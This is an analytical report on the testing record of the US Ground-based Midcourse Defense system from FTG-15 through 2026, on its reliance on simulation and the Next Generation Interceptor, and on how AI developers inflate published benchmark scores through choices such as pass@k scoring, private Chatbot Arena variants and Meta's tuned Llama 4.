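FTG-15 was the first GMD test against a target of intercontinental range. A week later, Vice Admiral James Syring, the agency's director, told a House committee that the test was "actually an exact replica" of what the country would face if North Korea fired a missile at it. He explained that the agency had moved the scenario south. A radar on Wake Island stood in for those in Japan, the floating radar for the one in Alaska, and the interceptor flew from California. He acknowledged that in a real attack crews would fire more than one interceptor.

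In *Incremental Progress but No Realistic Capability*, a Union of Concerned Scientists paper, Grego and Wright (2018) used warnings to ships and aircraft, Syring's testimony and the agency's video to reconstruct the flight. The target flew from Kwajalein and had a range of at most 5,800 kilometers. The kill vehicle met it nearly head-on, about 740 kilometers up, at a closing speed of 10 kilometers per second, compared with 7.4 in the first tests. At the higher speed, a kill vehicle that detects its target 700 kilometers away has 70 seconds before impact instead of 95.

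Their figures support part of Syring's claim. A North Korean missile aimed at the interceptors in Fort Greely, Alaska, would fly about 5,800 kilometers, and an interceptor would meet it at nearly the same speed. But a missile with that range could not reach Hawaii or the contiguous United States. A missile aimed at Los Angeles would have to fly 9,300 kilometers, and its engines would have to accelerate it to 6.7 kilometers per second instead of 5.9.

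Grego and Wright considered an attack on Alaska unlikely because North Korea's missiles are inaccurate. If half of all warheads land within a distance C of the point they are aimed at, the probability that a given warhead lands within a distance R is

1 − exp(−0.69 (R/C)²).

They assumed that C was 10 kilometers, which they thought generous to North Korea, and that the warhead had a yield of 150 kilotons. The warhead would have to explode within 0.8 kilometers of its aim point to disable all the silos at Fort Greely, and the probability of that is less than 1 percent. For Anchorage they calculated a 12 percent probability, but this was for the whole zone of heavy blast damage, 3.7 kilometers in radius, falling inside the main part of the city, which they took to be 8 kilometers in radius. By the same formula, the probability that the zone would overlap at least part of the city is about 61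 percent. Their argument works for the silos but not for the city, so Syring's choice of scenario was more defensible than they acknowledged.

Their objections to the test conditions are stronger:

- **Lighting.** The Sun was behind the kill vehicle and lit the target, as in every earlier success. Syring answered that this was "within the operational envelope," but an attacker could choose another hour.
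- **Motion.** In the video the mock warhead is very steady, as in the early tests. A North Korean warhead might not be, and North Korea could also leave it attached to the last rocket stage, in which case the kill vehicle might hit the longer object in the wrong place.
- **Radar.** The floating radar produces much finer detail than the two Alaskan radars it replaced. One of those cannot resolve details smaller than a meter, and the other cannot resolve details smaller than five meters.
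- **Decoys.** Syring confirmed that the target included decoys, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*, and said that intelligence forecasts guided the test program. But the three objects in the video differ plainly in brightness.

The public video is limited evidence because it leaves out some of the data that the kill vehicle used, but nothing in it suggests that any object imitated the warhead. Syring's phrase fairly describes the speed and angle of the collision, but not the target's appearance or the quality of the radar data.

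The operational test office, DOT&E, rated GMD more favorably than the critics did. Its assessment for 2014 credited GMD with a "partial capability" against simple missiles. On June 6, 2017, it wrote that GMD had demonstrated a capability against a small number of missiles "with simple countermeasures," provided that the full set of sensors was available. An upgrade was reasonable, because a new kill vehicle and an improved rocket had worked at a longer range. But the condition about sensors matters a lot, because the floating radar is not normally stationed where it could help against a North Korean missile. DOT&E and Syring classified FTG-15 as a developmental test, although Lewis and Grego list it as operational.

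### Two interceptors, 13 years late

GMD crews plan to fire several interceptors at each target, but the agency had never tested this. It first scheduled a two-interceptor, or salvo, test for 2006 and then postponed it seven times, according to GAO. It canceled one version, planned for fiscal 2011, after FTG-06 failed.

The kill vehicle needed a software upgrade for FTG-11, and by mid-2017 that upgrade was running late. In 2018, while planning the test, the program found problems with how the new software performed. The agency had just postponed FTG-11 again to make room for other tests, which left time to correct the problems. GAO cited the episode as evidence of the value of rigorous and frequent testing.

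The fault was in the upgrade, not in the software already deployed, and the agency has not said publicly what it was. The need for an upgrade suggests that the older kill vehicles lacked some function that the test required, more than a decade after the first interceptors entered their silos. An earlier test might have exposed the gap. In 2015, Gilmore had described a similar case, in which planning for a flight with countermeasures but no interception attempt revealed problems with GMD's discrimination before anything was launched.

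On March 25, 2019, the agency launched two interceptors less than a minute apart in a test called FTG-11. The first destroyed the mock warhead, and the second then hit one of the remaining objects, as it was designed to. DOT&E called FTG-11 the first operational flight test of GMD. It also described the target as representative of a real threat, which it had not said of any GMD target from 2010 to 2014.

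The second hit showed that a kill vehicle could find a suitable object after the first collision, but not whether the second interceptor would have stopped the warhead if the first had missed. The defense also has to judge quickly whether the first shot worked, and DOT&E considered the agency's method for doing this promising but unfinished.

By then the Missile Defense Agency was reconsidering whether to field interceptors before testing them. After North Korea's missile advances in 2017, it had sped up work on a Redesigned Kill Vehicle and reduced the number of flight tests required before production. Design and manufacturing problems then delayed the project by probably more than two years and added nearly $600 million to its cost. In March 2019 the agency's deputy director said it would be wrong to repeat "what the Missile Defense Agency did years ago," which was to produce interceptors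 first and deal with their reliability afterward. The Pentagon stopped work on the kill vehicle in May and ended the program in August.

### Why the success rates differ

The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (December 2018) gives two very different success rates, one for GMD alone and one for GMD combined with systems that defend against shorter-range missiles. The table adds two narrower counts from the same list of flights, and its last column counts the glancing blow of FTG-02 as a failure.

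| Attempts counted, through 2018 | Agency's scoring | FTG-02 as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| All systems that destroy by collision, since 2001 | 86 of 105 (82%) | 85 of 105 (81%) |
| GMD since 1999 | 10 of 18 (56%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| GMD since December 2004 | 5 of 10 (50%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| GMD since 2006, with interceptors like those in service | 5 of 8 (63%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |

The combined figure mostly reflects other systems, since GMD accounts for only 15 of the 105 attempts. GMD hit in nine of its attempts, or 60 percent, while the other systems hit in 77 of 90, or 86 percent. Patriot and THAAD use different hardware and intercept slower missiles late in their flight. The agency also mixes units when it credits THAAD with "15 successful intercepts in 13 attempts," presumably because it counted some flights with two interceptions as one attempt.

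The GMD counts cover different sets of tests. The record since 1999 includes ten flights with prototype kill vehicles that never went into service. Grego and Wright start their count in December 2004, so it covers the period after deployment but includes two prototypes that never left the ground. The last row is the best guide to the interceptors in the silos, though it covers only eight flights and three versions of the kill vehicle. If FTG-02 counts as a failure, the CE-I had succeeded in two of four attempts, the CE-II in one of three and the CE-II Block I in its only one.

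### What the record implies about a salvo

Four successes in ten attempts give an estimated success rate of 40 percent for each interceptor, but with so few attempts the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 12 to 74 percent. If the true rate were 12 percent, a program would get four or more hits in ten only about one time in 40, and four or fewer would be just as rare if the true rate were 74 percent.

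With a success rate p for each interceptor, at least one of four independent shots succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴.

| Success rate of one interceptor | Probability that at least one of four succeeds |
|---|---|
| 12% (low end of the interval) | 40% |
| 40% (the record) | 87% |
| 74% (high end) | 99.5% |

As of 2017, the flight record was consistent with anything from a salvo that usually failed to one that almost never did. The calculation also treats all ten attempts as trials of the same weapon under the same conditions. The agency had corrected several faults by 2017, so the interceptors in service may have been more reliable than their record suggested. A real attack may also have been harder than the tests, in which case they would have performed worse.

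Officials were much more definite. Mostly Missile Defense's *Updated List of Claims about GMD Effectiveness (April 14, 2016)* (2016) collects their statements:

- In March 2003 Edward Aldridge, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, told senators that effectiveness would be "in the 90 percent range," since crews could fire two interceptors at each target.
- On June 16, 2009, Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, then the agency's director, put the chance of stopping a North Korean missile at "ninety percent plus." About two days later Charles McQueary, the departing head of the operational test office, said only that there was "a reasonable chance."
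- On December 1, 2010, O'Reilly said that the probability of intercepting a single Iranian missile was "well in the high 90s." FTG-06a failed two weeks later.
- On July 9, 2013, four days after FTG-07 failed, the Pentagon's press secretary said that the military was confident it could defend the country.

The high figures are arithmetically plausible. Prototypes had hit in five of eight attempts when Aldridge spoke, and two independent shots at that rate would succeed 86 percent of the time. Four independent shots would reach 90 percent if each interceptor had a 44 percent success rate, and 97 percent if each had a 58 percent success rate. Lieutenant General David Mann, who commanded the Army's missile defense forces, made the reasoning fairly explicit in 2014, when he said the rules for firing interceptors would address some of the uncertainty about their reliability.

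The weak point is again the assumption that interceptors fail independently. Grego identifies at least two faults that many interceptors shared, in the CE-II's guidance system and in the batteries. When O'Reilly gave his estimate in 2010, every CE-II had the guidance fault that would soon cause FTG-06a to fail, so firing four of them would have helped much less than the formula implies.

Decoys could have the same effect. Suppose there is a probability q that an attacker's trick fools every kill vehicle in the salvo, and that the interceptors otherwise perform as they did in tests. The probability of stopping the warhead is then

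(1 − q) × (1 − (1 − p)⁴).

If p is 40 percent and q is 50 percent, the result falls from 87 percent to about 44 percent. Adding interceptors would barely help, because even an unlimited number could not raise the result above 50 percent.

A perfect test record would not remove this limit. Ten hits in ten attempts would have put the 95 percent interval for a single interceptor at 69 to 100 percent, and even at 69 percent, at least one of four independent shots would hit 99 percent of the time. But those ten hits could not be used to estimate q unless some of the flights had included the kind of trick in question, and no flight through 2019 had included complex countermeasures. The 50 percent figure is only an illustration, and perhaps nobody outside North Korea knows how well its disguises would work, but the risk is probably not negligible. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) reaches the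 same conclusion about North Korea's ability to build countermeasures as Sessler and colleagues did in 2000, and adds that North Korea might be able to buy the technology abroad.

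## Fewer interception flights and more simulation, 2020 to 2026

The Missile Defense Agency attempted six GMD interceptions from 2010 to 2019 but only one between January 2020 and September 2025. It had to rely more on computer simulation to judge whether the system would work, while auditors and the Pentagon's test office doubted some of the models.

### FTG-12

On December 11, 2023, in test FTG-12, a C-17 transport plane launched a two-stage target missile over the Pacific. *This Is Exactly How The Latest Ballistic Missile Defense Test Worked*, an article on the defense news site TWZ, describes the engagement from the agency's own account. A transportable radar detected the target soon after launch and sent its track to a fire-control center in Colorado, which used it to direct the agency's large floating radar. That radar examined the objects and sent back an assessment of which one was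 the warhead. The interceptor took off from Vandenberg just after 6:30 a.m. Its kill vehicle received corrections from the floating radar, found the target with its own sensor and hit it.

The new element was the rocket, which released its kill vehicle during the second of its three stages and never used the third. Releasing the kill vehicle earlier lets it start steering sooner, so operators can wait longer before firing and still reach a missile that is already close. Boeing (2023) said the change gave operators "more time, space, and flexibility." The Missile Defense Agency's *Flight Test Ground Based Midcourse Defense-12 (FTG-12)* (2023) presented the flight as a demonstration that GMD could engage threats faster.

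The flight was good evidence for that claim, but in some respects it was an easier test than the two before it. The target was an intermediate-range missile, which flies at most 5,500 kilometers, whereas FTG-15 and FTG-11 used intercontinental-range targets. Boeing called the target "threat-representative," but a North Korean missile of that class could not reach the interceptors at Fort Greely, about 5,800 kilometers away. A shorter flight may have suited the purpose of the test, because it leaves the defense less time. The target carried countermeasures, which the agency did not describe. The floating radar operated from what the agency called its "test support position," and as in FTG-15, it might not be so well placed in an attack.

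FTG-12 may have been the last such flight for some time. Northrop Grumman called it the program's "final slated flight test." DOT&E's published list of tests for fiscal 2025, which ended that September, contains no further GMD interception attempt, and there appears to have been none since. The nearest equivalent was FTX-26a in June 2025, when the new Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska tracked a target resembling an intercontinental missile and passed the data to GMD, which simulated an interception. The flight tested the radar and the communications, but not a kill vehicle's ability to find and hit a target.

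### Why so few flights took place on time

Other missile defense programs also flew fewer tests than planned. In 2020 GAO compared ten years of the agency's test plans with the flights that followed for GMD, the ship-based Aegis system, THAAD and the sensors. The agency had conducted only 37 percent of the planned tests as originally scheduled. The other 63 percent includes postponed tests, which GAO counted again in each new year's plan, so one repeatedly postponed flight could lower the figure several times.

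The fiscal 2019 plan shows how the delays accumulated. The agency had scheduled seven flight tests, all of which it had already postponed at least once. It completed two of them and flew eight others that it had added later. GAO attributed the decade's changes to late development, shortages of targets and test ranges, and revised test objectives. The plans added to the delays by leaving little time between flights. Officials told GAO in 2015 that they made no allowance for failures or repeat tests.

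Postponed flights also reduced the data available for simulation. Before delivering the third phase of its missile defense for Europe, the agency cut flight tests against intermediate-range missiles by 80 percent. It also dropped a planned flight test against several missiles at once. Without that test, testers could not certify the computer models of Aegis for such an attack, although ground tests in fiscal 2019 relied on those models.

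### How simulation extends a few flights

Flight tests alone could never cover every plausible attack. Suppose an attack can vary in ten ways, such as the missile's path, the time of day and the type of decoy, with three possibilities for each. That makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different attacks. GAO calculated in 2024 that GMD had averaged one interception test every 1.73 years. At that rate, testing each attack once would take about 100,000 years. Some tests would also be unsafe to fly.

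The agency therefore runs ground tests. Engineers connect computer models of the radars, command posts and interceptors to some of the real hardware and software in a network. They feed a simulated attack into the network and record how each part responds. They can then change the attack and run the test again at far less cost than a flight.

The results are useful only if the models behave like the real equipment. According to GAO, the Pentagon checks this in three steps:

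- **Verification** establishes that the software matches its designers' description and specifications.
- **Validation** establishes how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use.
- **Accreditation** is an official certification that the model and its data are acceptable for a specific purpose.

For operational tests of missile defense, an independent test agency examines the evidence and advises the general in charge of the Army Test and Evaluation Command, who decides whether to accredit the model. The accreditation applies only to the stated purpose. A radar model that is adequate for testing communications may be too crude to estimate how often the defense would mistake a decoy for a warhead.

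Engineers need flight tests to validate a model. They simulate the same event and compare the results with what the radars and the kill vehicle measured. Agreement gives them reason to trust the model under similar conditions, but it is weak evidence for the model's predictions under very different ones. If every flight used a steady warhead and decoys that looked unlike it, the flights cannot show that the model is right about a tumbling warhead among decoys that closely resemble it.

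Running the model more often does not solve this problem. If the defense succeeds in 900 of 1,000 simulated engagements, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about two percentage points. That margin describes uncertainty about the success rate inside the model. If the simulated decoys are too easy to recognize, a million runs would shrink the margin without correcting the error the decoys introduce.

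### Models that outperformed the equipment

In 2018 GAO reported that the Missile Defense Agency had repeatedly delivered new capabilities after operational ground tests that used many unaccredited models. The independent test agency said it had never received all the necessary data on time. Missile Defense Agency officials replied that the data requirements had recently changed. The test agency had tightened its ratings in 2015, which gives some support to that explanation, but GAO had found similar problems since 2009.

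Some models failed for technical reasons. When the test agency compared simulated radar tracks with real ones in 2016, it found that several modeled radars performed better than the actual radars. As a result, the ground tests overstated the ability of Aegis ships to launch interceptors using data from a distant sensor. Other models left out much of the debris that a collision produces, which made it hard to judge how well the defense could tell whether the first shot had worked, or find the warhead again if it had not.

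In one ground test, the software representing one part of the defense rejected the simulated missiles that the testers had supplied and ran its own internal version instead, so the parts were not all responding to the same attack. The test network did not record enough data to show whether other parts had also run their own versions. The test agency had never accredited the models of enemy missiles in time for an operational ground test.

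Small errors of this kind multiply. Suppose a hypothetical interception requires four steps: detecting the missile, identifying the warhead, guiding the interceptor and hitting the target. If each step actually works 80 percent of the time, the interception succeeds 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, of the time. A simulation that uses 90 percent for each step gives 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. This is why a moderately optimistic radar model can matter a great deal.

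Commanders and members of Congress had little chance of noticing such errors. In its documents on each new capability and its limits, the agency did not mention whether the models were accredited or how their faults had affected the results. GAO recommended that the agency communicate these limitations, and the Pentagon agreed.

By fiscal 2024 the models had improved, and the test agency had accredited more than 90 percent of those representing sensors and other parts of the defense in ground tests, according to DOT&E. DOT&E still judged the simulations "not adequate to conduct operational assessments," because the newer models of enemy missiles and the models of debris remained unaccredited. The share of accredited models therefore overstates how ready the simulations are. The defense's own radars are easier to model because the Pentagon owns them and can measure them at any time. The unaccredited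 models represent what those radars would have to recognize in an attack. Validating the debris models requires flights against targets with realistic payloads, so more computing power cannot replace those flights.

### The next interceptor

The Next Generation Interceptor (NGI) will depend heavily on simulation. Lockheed Martin is developing it to supplement and eventually replace GMD's aging interceptors, and each rocket will carry several kill vehicles instead of one. The Pentagon wanted the first NGIs in service in 2028. Its cost office estimated that developing, building and operating an initial 20, plus test articles, would cost more than $17 billion.

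The same cost office told GAO in 2024 that the agency would use simulations to check the design "in lieu of more extensive flight testing." Its officials warned that inadequate simulations could leave some of the most critical questions about NGI's performance unanswered. The Pentagon's research office had rated the program's technical risk as high in 2022, partly because the models could not yet represent certain interception conditions. GAO could not publish details of these conditions but found that they matched how commanders intended to use the interceptor.

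The Missile Defense Agency disagreed that the models put its near-term assessments at risk, but accepted that they were a risk to ground tests due to start in 2026. It planned to develop a digital simulator of the whole defense alongside NGI, but by February 2024 it had told the independent test agency that it was suspending work on the simulator for several years.

The flight schedule also looked optimistic. Production and fielding depended on three successful interception tests within two years, and GMD had not achieved more than two in any two-year period since 2006. GMD interceptors destroyed the target in 11 of 20 attempts. At that rate, three tests in a row would succeed only 17 percent of the time (0.55³), compared with 73 percent if each test had a 90 percent chance. GMD's last four tests all succeeded, so the overall record may understate the chance of success. But NGI is a new design,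 and the Pentagon plans to make each flight harder than the one before. The requirement is still much stricter than in 2004, when the agency put interceptors into silos before their design had hit a target.

The Pentagon rejected four of GAO's five recommendations on NGI, then took steps that led GAO to close all five as implemented. The Missile Defense Agency roughly tripled its five-year request for modeling and simulation in its fiscal 2027 budget submission, adding about $100 million a year, according to GAO. It also planned a cloud-based simulation for NGI's integration tests. GAO closed the recommendations based on plans and a budget request. The Missile Defense Agency still has to build the models, and the test agency has to accredit them.

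The agency had planned to complete the interceptor's critical design review in fiscal 2025. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reported in August 2026 that motor problems had delayed the program by 18 months and that the review had not yet taken place.

### The test office's report for fiscal 2025

DOT&E's finding on GMD was almost the same in fiscal 2025 as in fiscal 2024: the system has demonstrated a capability against a small number of missiles with ranges above 3,000 kilometers and simple countermeasures. The finding still relied on earlier flights because there was no new interception in fiscal 2025. DOT&E did not specify in the public chapter how many missiles count as a small number or which countermeasures count as simple, and it reserved further details for a classified report.

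DOT&E complains that the agency often designs flights to demonstrate a new capability rather than for realism. FTG-12 is a good example, since its main purpose was to show that the two-stage mode worked. An agency has to test new equipment, but when the next GMD interception may be years away, a flight without realistic countermeasures leaves modelers without data on them. DOT&E notes that enemy missiles are developing faster than the agency can produce new targets and threat models. It recommends models with adjustable features, so that testers can explore many variations of a missile without building a new model for each.

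| Subject | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GMD interceptions | One, FTG-12 | None; one simulated interception |
| Master test plan | DOT&E approved the September 2024 version | DOT&E rejected the next version in December 2024 |
| Test support ships | Two ships near the end of their lives, with a funding gap | Full funding to replace one, partial funding for a second |
| System-wide simulation | The agency removed funding | The agency restored none |
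| Unaccredited models | Newer enemy missiles, debris, Patriot | Significant gaps, including debris and Patriot |
| Listed events that DOT&E observed | 13 of 33 | 5 of 22 |

The ships were one of the main reasons DOT&E rejected the test plan. The *Pacific Tracker* and *Pacific Collector* support flight tests far from land, and NGI tests will require better shipboard radars. DOT&E had recommended fixing this before NGI testing begins. The agency has since received full funding to replace one ship and partial funding for a second ship and its radar, but it doesn't expect the new ships to be fully operational until fiscal 2030 and 2031. NGI's first flights could come before then, even with an 18-month delay.

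The new budget may not solve the simulation problem either. In fiscal 2024, the agency stopped funding a detailed digital model of the entire missile defense system. GAO describes the planned cloud-based simulation as support for NGI's near-term integration tests. That simulation may grow into a replacement for the canceled model, but the published plans do not establish that it will.

It is difficult to measure how the staff cuts that Hegseth ordered in May 2025 affected DOT&E's oversight of missile defense. DOT&E observed a much smaller share of the listed events in fiscal 2025 than in the year before, but most of that decline came before the order. It observed three of 14 events from October 2024 through May 2025 and two of eight from June through September, both of which were sets of computer runs. DOT&E approved the plan for FTX-26a, the year's most important test of GMD's new radar,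 but did not observe the flight.

### Evidence from combat

Supporters of missile defense now have evidence from attacks in which the enemy chose the missiles, the targets and the moment to fire. In April 2024 two Navy destroyers successfully engaged Iranian ballistic missiles aimed at Israel, using the SM-3 interceptor in combat for the first time. Aegis ships and THAAD helped defend Israel again in fiscal 2025. DOT&E reported that Patriot "showed some capability" against a salvo Iran fired at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar during Iran's 12-day war with Israel.

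This evidence shows that crews can use some American missile defenses successfully against a real opponent, under pressure and with several missiles in the air, which answers one old objection to scripted testing. The Missile Defense Agency has also used the combat data to improve its software and choose which features to add to future tests.

It is less clear how often the defenses succeeded, because DOT&E's public chapters do not list how many missiles each system engaged, how many interceptors it fired or how many missiles got through. DOT&E itself has no access to the Army's data for assessing Patriot's performance. Combat has also interfered with testing. The agency canceled a THAAD flight test in fiscal 2024 because the equipment and crews were unavailable, partly due to real-world events. The last test to use a THAAD interceptor was in fiscal 2019, and the next is due in fiscal 2027.

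Some of the combat evidence does apply to GMD. The SM-3 also destroys its target by colliding with it in space, so its success supports the basic method. The transportable radars that tracked Iranian missiles are the same type as the one that first detected the target in FTG-12. The command network that carried warnings between American units in the Middle East also connects GMD to its sensors. If these parts work during a real attack, there is less reason to expect them to cause GMD to fail.

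But GMD's rocket and kill vehicle were not used in these battles, and they would face a faster target. If we ignore the curve of the Earth, a missile needs a speed of about √(gR) to travel a distance R, where g is the acceleration of gravity. That is 3.8 kilometers per second for 1,500 kilometers, roughly the distance from central Iran to Israel. Grego and Wright calculated that a North Korean missile would need 6.7 kilometers per second to reach Los Angeles. Unlike Patriot and, in many cases, THAAD, GMD cannot intercept inside the atmosphere, where light decoys fall behind the warhead. DOT&E does not report whether the Iranian missiles released decoys in space, so their interception is not evidence that GMD could recognize a disguised warhead.

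The combat record of other systems therefore does not contradict the American Physical Society's 2025 conclusion that nobody has shown GMD to be reliably effective. DOT&E reviewed both GMD and the regional systems after the fighting and did not upgrade its finding on GMD.

### The Golden Dome tests

The Pentagon's newest program, Golden Dome, is a planned shield for the entire United States that would combine existing defenses with new sensors and weapons on land, at sea, in the air and in space. In August 2026 its director, General Michael Guetlein, revealed that the program had held its first two large tests. He called them very promising but gave few details beyond saying that one took place in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

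Two weeks later his deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said the program's test events were "designed to validate software" and to check new links between sensors and weapons. He said they were also meant to strain the test sites more than any earlier event. The program invited companies to watch, including some without contracts. Validating software and checking links are sensible goals for a first test, because a defense with so many parts cannot work unless the parts exchange data quickly and correctly.

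But success at this stage would provide little evidence of whether Golden Dome could stop an attack. DefenseScoop's account includes no number of targets, interception results or description of countermeasures. White Sands is also far too small for an intercontinental missile's full flight. Guetlein's favorable description may be accurate for the software, but outsiders cannot check it, partly because the Pentagon has not published the system's design.

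Gibson promised "bigger and more complex" tests over the following year and said the program wanted to find out where the technology fails. Whether it can do so depends on Congress, because most of the money requested for fiscal 2027 requires a separate budget bill. The program projects a total cost of $180 billion, but some independent estimates exceed $1 trillion.

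## Published AI benchmark scores, 2023 to 2026: when the developer wants a high number

AI developers publish test results far more often than the Missile Defense Agency does. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of its rivals, and high scores attract customers. Because a benchmark run costs much less than an interception flight, the company can try several settings before it decides which result to publish.

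### How a developer produces a launch score

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, became a standard part of model launches after OpenAI published it in August 2024. Each problem comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the description and the project's code and has to write a fix. Software then runs two sets of tests that the model doesn't see on the changed code. The first set failed before the fix and should now pass, and the second passed before and should still pass.

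Even when the set of problems is fixed, whoever runs the test has many choices to make. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes the choices for its own runs in detail on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The prompt tells the model not to change the tests, because a model that sensibly renamed a function could otherwise fail when the tests used the old name. The model can run commands and edit files, but it has no internet access, and Epoch AI deletes the later history of each project, where the model could find the human solution. The model can use up to two million new tokens, the word fragments that it reads and writes.

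Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 problems because they do not run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 problems for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These omissions probably matter little. Leaving out 16 problems could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and it changed the score of one model that Epoch AI checked by 0.1. The software around the model matters more. When Epoch AI improved that software and raised the token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly.

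Google's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3.5 Flash explains that most of the rival scores in its table come from the rivals' own reports, so the columns may reflect different prompts and tools. SWE-bench's general leaderboard accepts anything from a simple program to a system that writes several solutions and reviews them. On a separate list for comparing models, every model uses the same basic tools. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a full run of that list because the developers had not reported the results themselves.

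Google's (2025) table for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how mixing single-attempt and multiple-attempt scores can change a ranking. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Gemini scored 84.0 percent with a single attempt per question, ahead of Grok 3 at 80.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 78.2. With multiple attempts, Grok scored 84.6 and Claude 84.8. Google put the two kinds of score on separate rows and gave no multiple-attempt score for Gemini. If it had printed only the highest available score for each model, Gemini would have ranked last of the three.

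### What several tries do to a score

Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of solving each task on any one try, and its tries are independent. Its score on three tries depends on the tester's scoring rule.

| A task counts as solved if | Formula | Score when p = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| The only try is right | p | 60% |
| Any of three tries is right | 1 − (1 − p)³ | 94% |
| At least two of three are right | 3p² − 2p³ | 65% |
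| All three are right | p³ | 22% |

Researchers write the any-of-k rule as pass@k and the all-of-k rule as pass^k. The gap between the two scores depends on how the model's errors are distributed across tasks and attempts. A model that solved six tasks in ten every time and never solved the other four would score 60 percent under every rule. If a developer publishes both scores, readers can see whether the model makes random errors or lacks particular abilities.

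Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3 Deep Think reports one physics benchmark as pass@8 for every model, which makes the comparison fair.

Choosing a setting after seeing the results can also raise a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, includes a correction that Fable 5 did best on the Vending-Bench test at "high effort," not "max effort." More computing doesn't always raise a score. A developer that runs several effort levels and reports the highest result will gain something from luck.

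### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which later changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena, opened in 2023. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from the results of their matches. On the scale commonly used for such rankings, model A beats model B with probability

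1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their scores. A lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It also sampled contests in early 2025 to identify unreleased models competing under false names. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten between January and March. Providers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped.

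Each measured score is the model's true score plus an error that depends on who happened to vote. If a provider submits several variants and keeps the highest score, it tends to pick one whose error raised its score. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

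Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but choosing the highest score benefits from that noise. The intervals allow a rough estimate of the gain. A 95 percent interval of about ±21 points implies a standard error of 10.7. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the higher of two measurements exceeds the true score by an average of 0.56 standard errors (6 points), the highest of ten by 1.54 (16 points), and the highest of 27 by about 2.0 (21 points).

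Singh and colleagues put the gain in their simulation at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that these figures depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected that gain to disappear as new votes came in. The rough estimate above is much closer to Arena's figure. A 21-point lead corresponds to only 53 percent of votes, but 17 points had been enough to pass four models.

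Real variants also differ from one another, so a provider that keeps the one voters like best gains a lasting advantage. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena's operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models match the preferences of millions of people. Whether it is positive depends on whether those preferences reflect general quality. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data. The version trained without Arena data had a win rate of 23.5 percent on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, compared with 49.9 percent for the version trained on 70 percent Arena data. The Arena data brought little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore cannot measure a gain on the leaderboard, but it is evidence that a model can learn the Arena's style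 without improving much elsewhere.

Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. The researchers accused the leaderboard's operator, Arena, of favoring a few large companies through an unstated policy. Arena answered that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit variants if it had capacity to test them, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

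Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every submitted score and to limit each provider to, for example, three private variants at a time. Arena instead promised to label a model's score "provisional" if its provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to keep the label until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. Those votes would remove the inflation that comes from choosing a variant that scored well partly by luck, but readers still wouldn't learn how many variants had failed.

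### The Llama 4 that the public could not use

When Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025, its *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reported that "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model scored 1,417 on LMArena, which put it second on the leaderboard. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers then noticed in Meta's documentation that the company had tuned this version for conversation and that it was not the version people could download. The Decoder (2025) reported from the published contests that the tuned version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

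Within days, the operators said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to suit human preferences. They released more than 2,000 contests for public review, promised to change their policies and added the public version of the model to the leaderboard. It ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

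A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experimented with "all types of custom variants." The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken the leaderboard's rules. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, denied a rumor that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. In a statement carried by VentureBeat, he attributed reports of uneven quality to the software other services used to run the models.

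In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks," according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was starting his own company and was openly critical of Meta, but his account of the method matches what Meta had disclosed about the leaderboard. It does not support the rumor about training on test questions.

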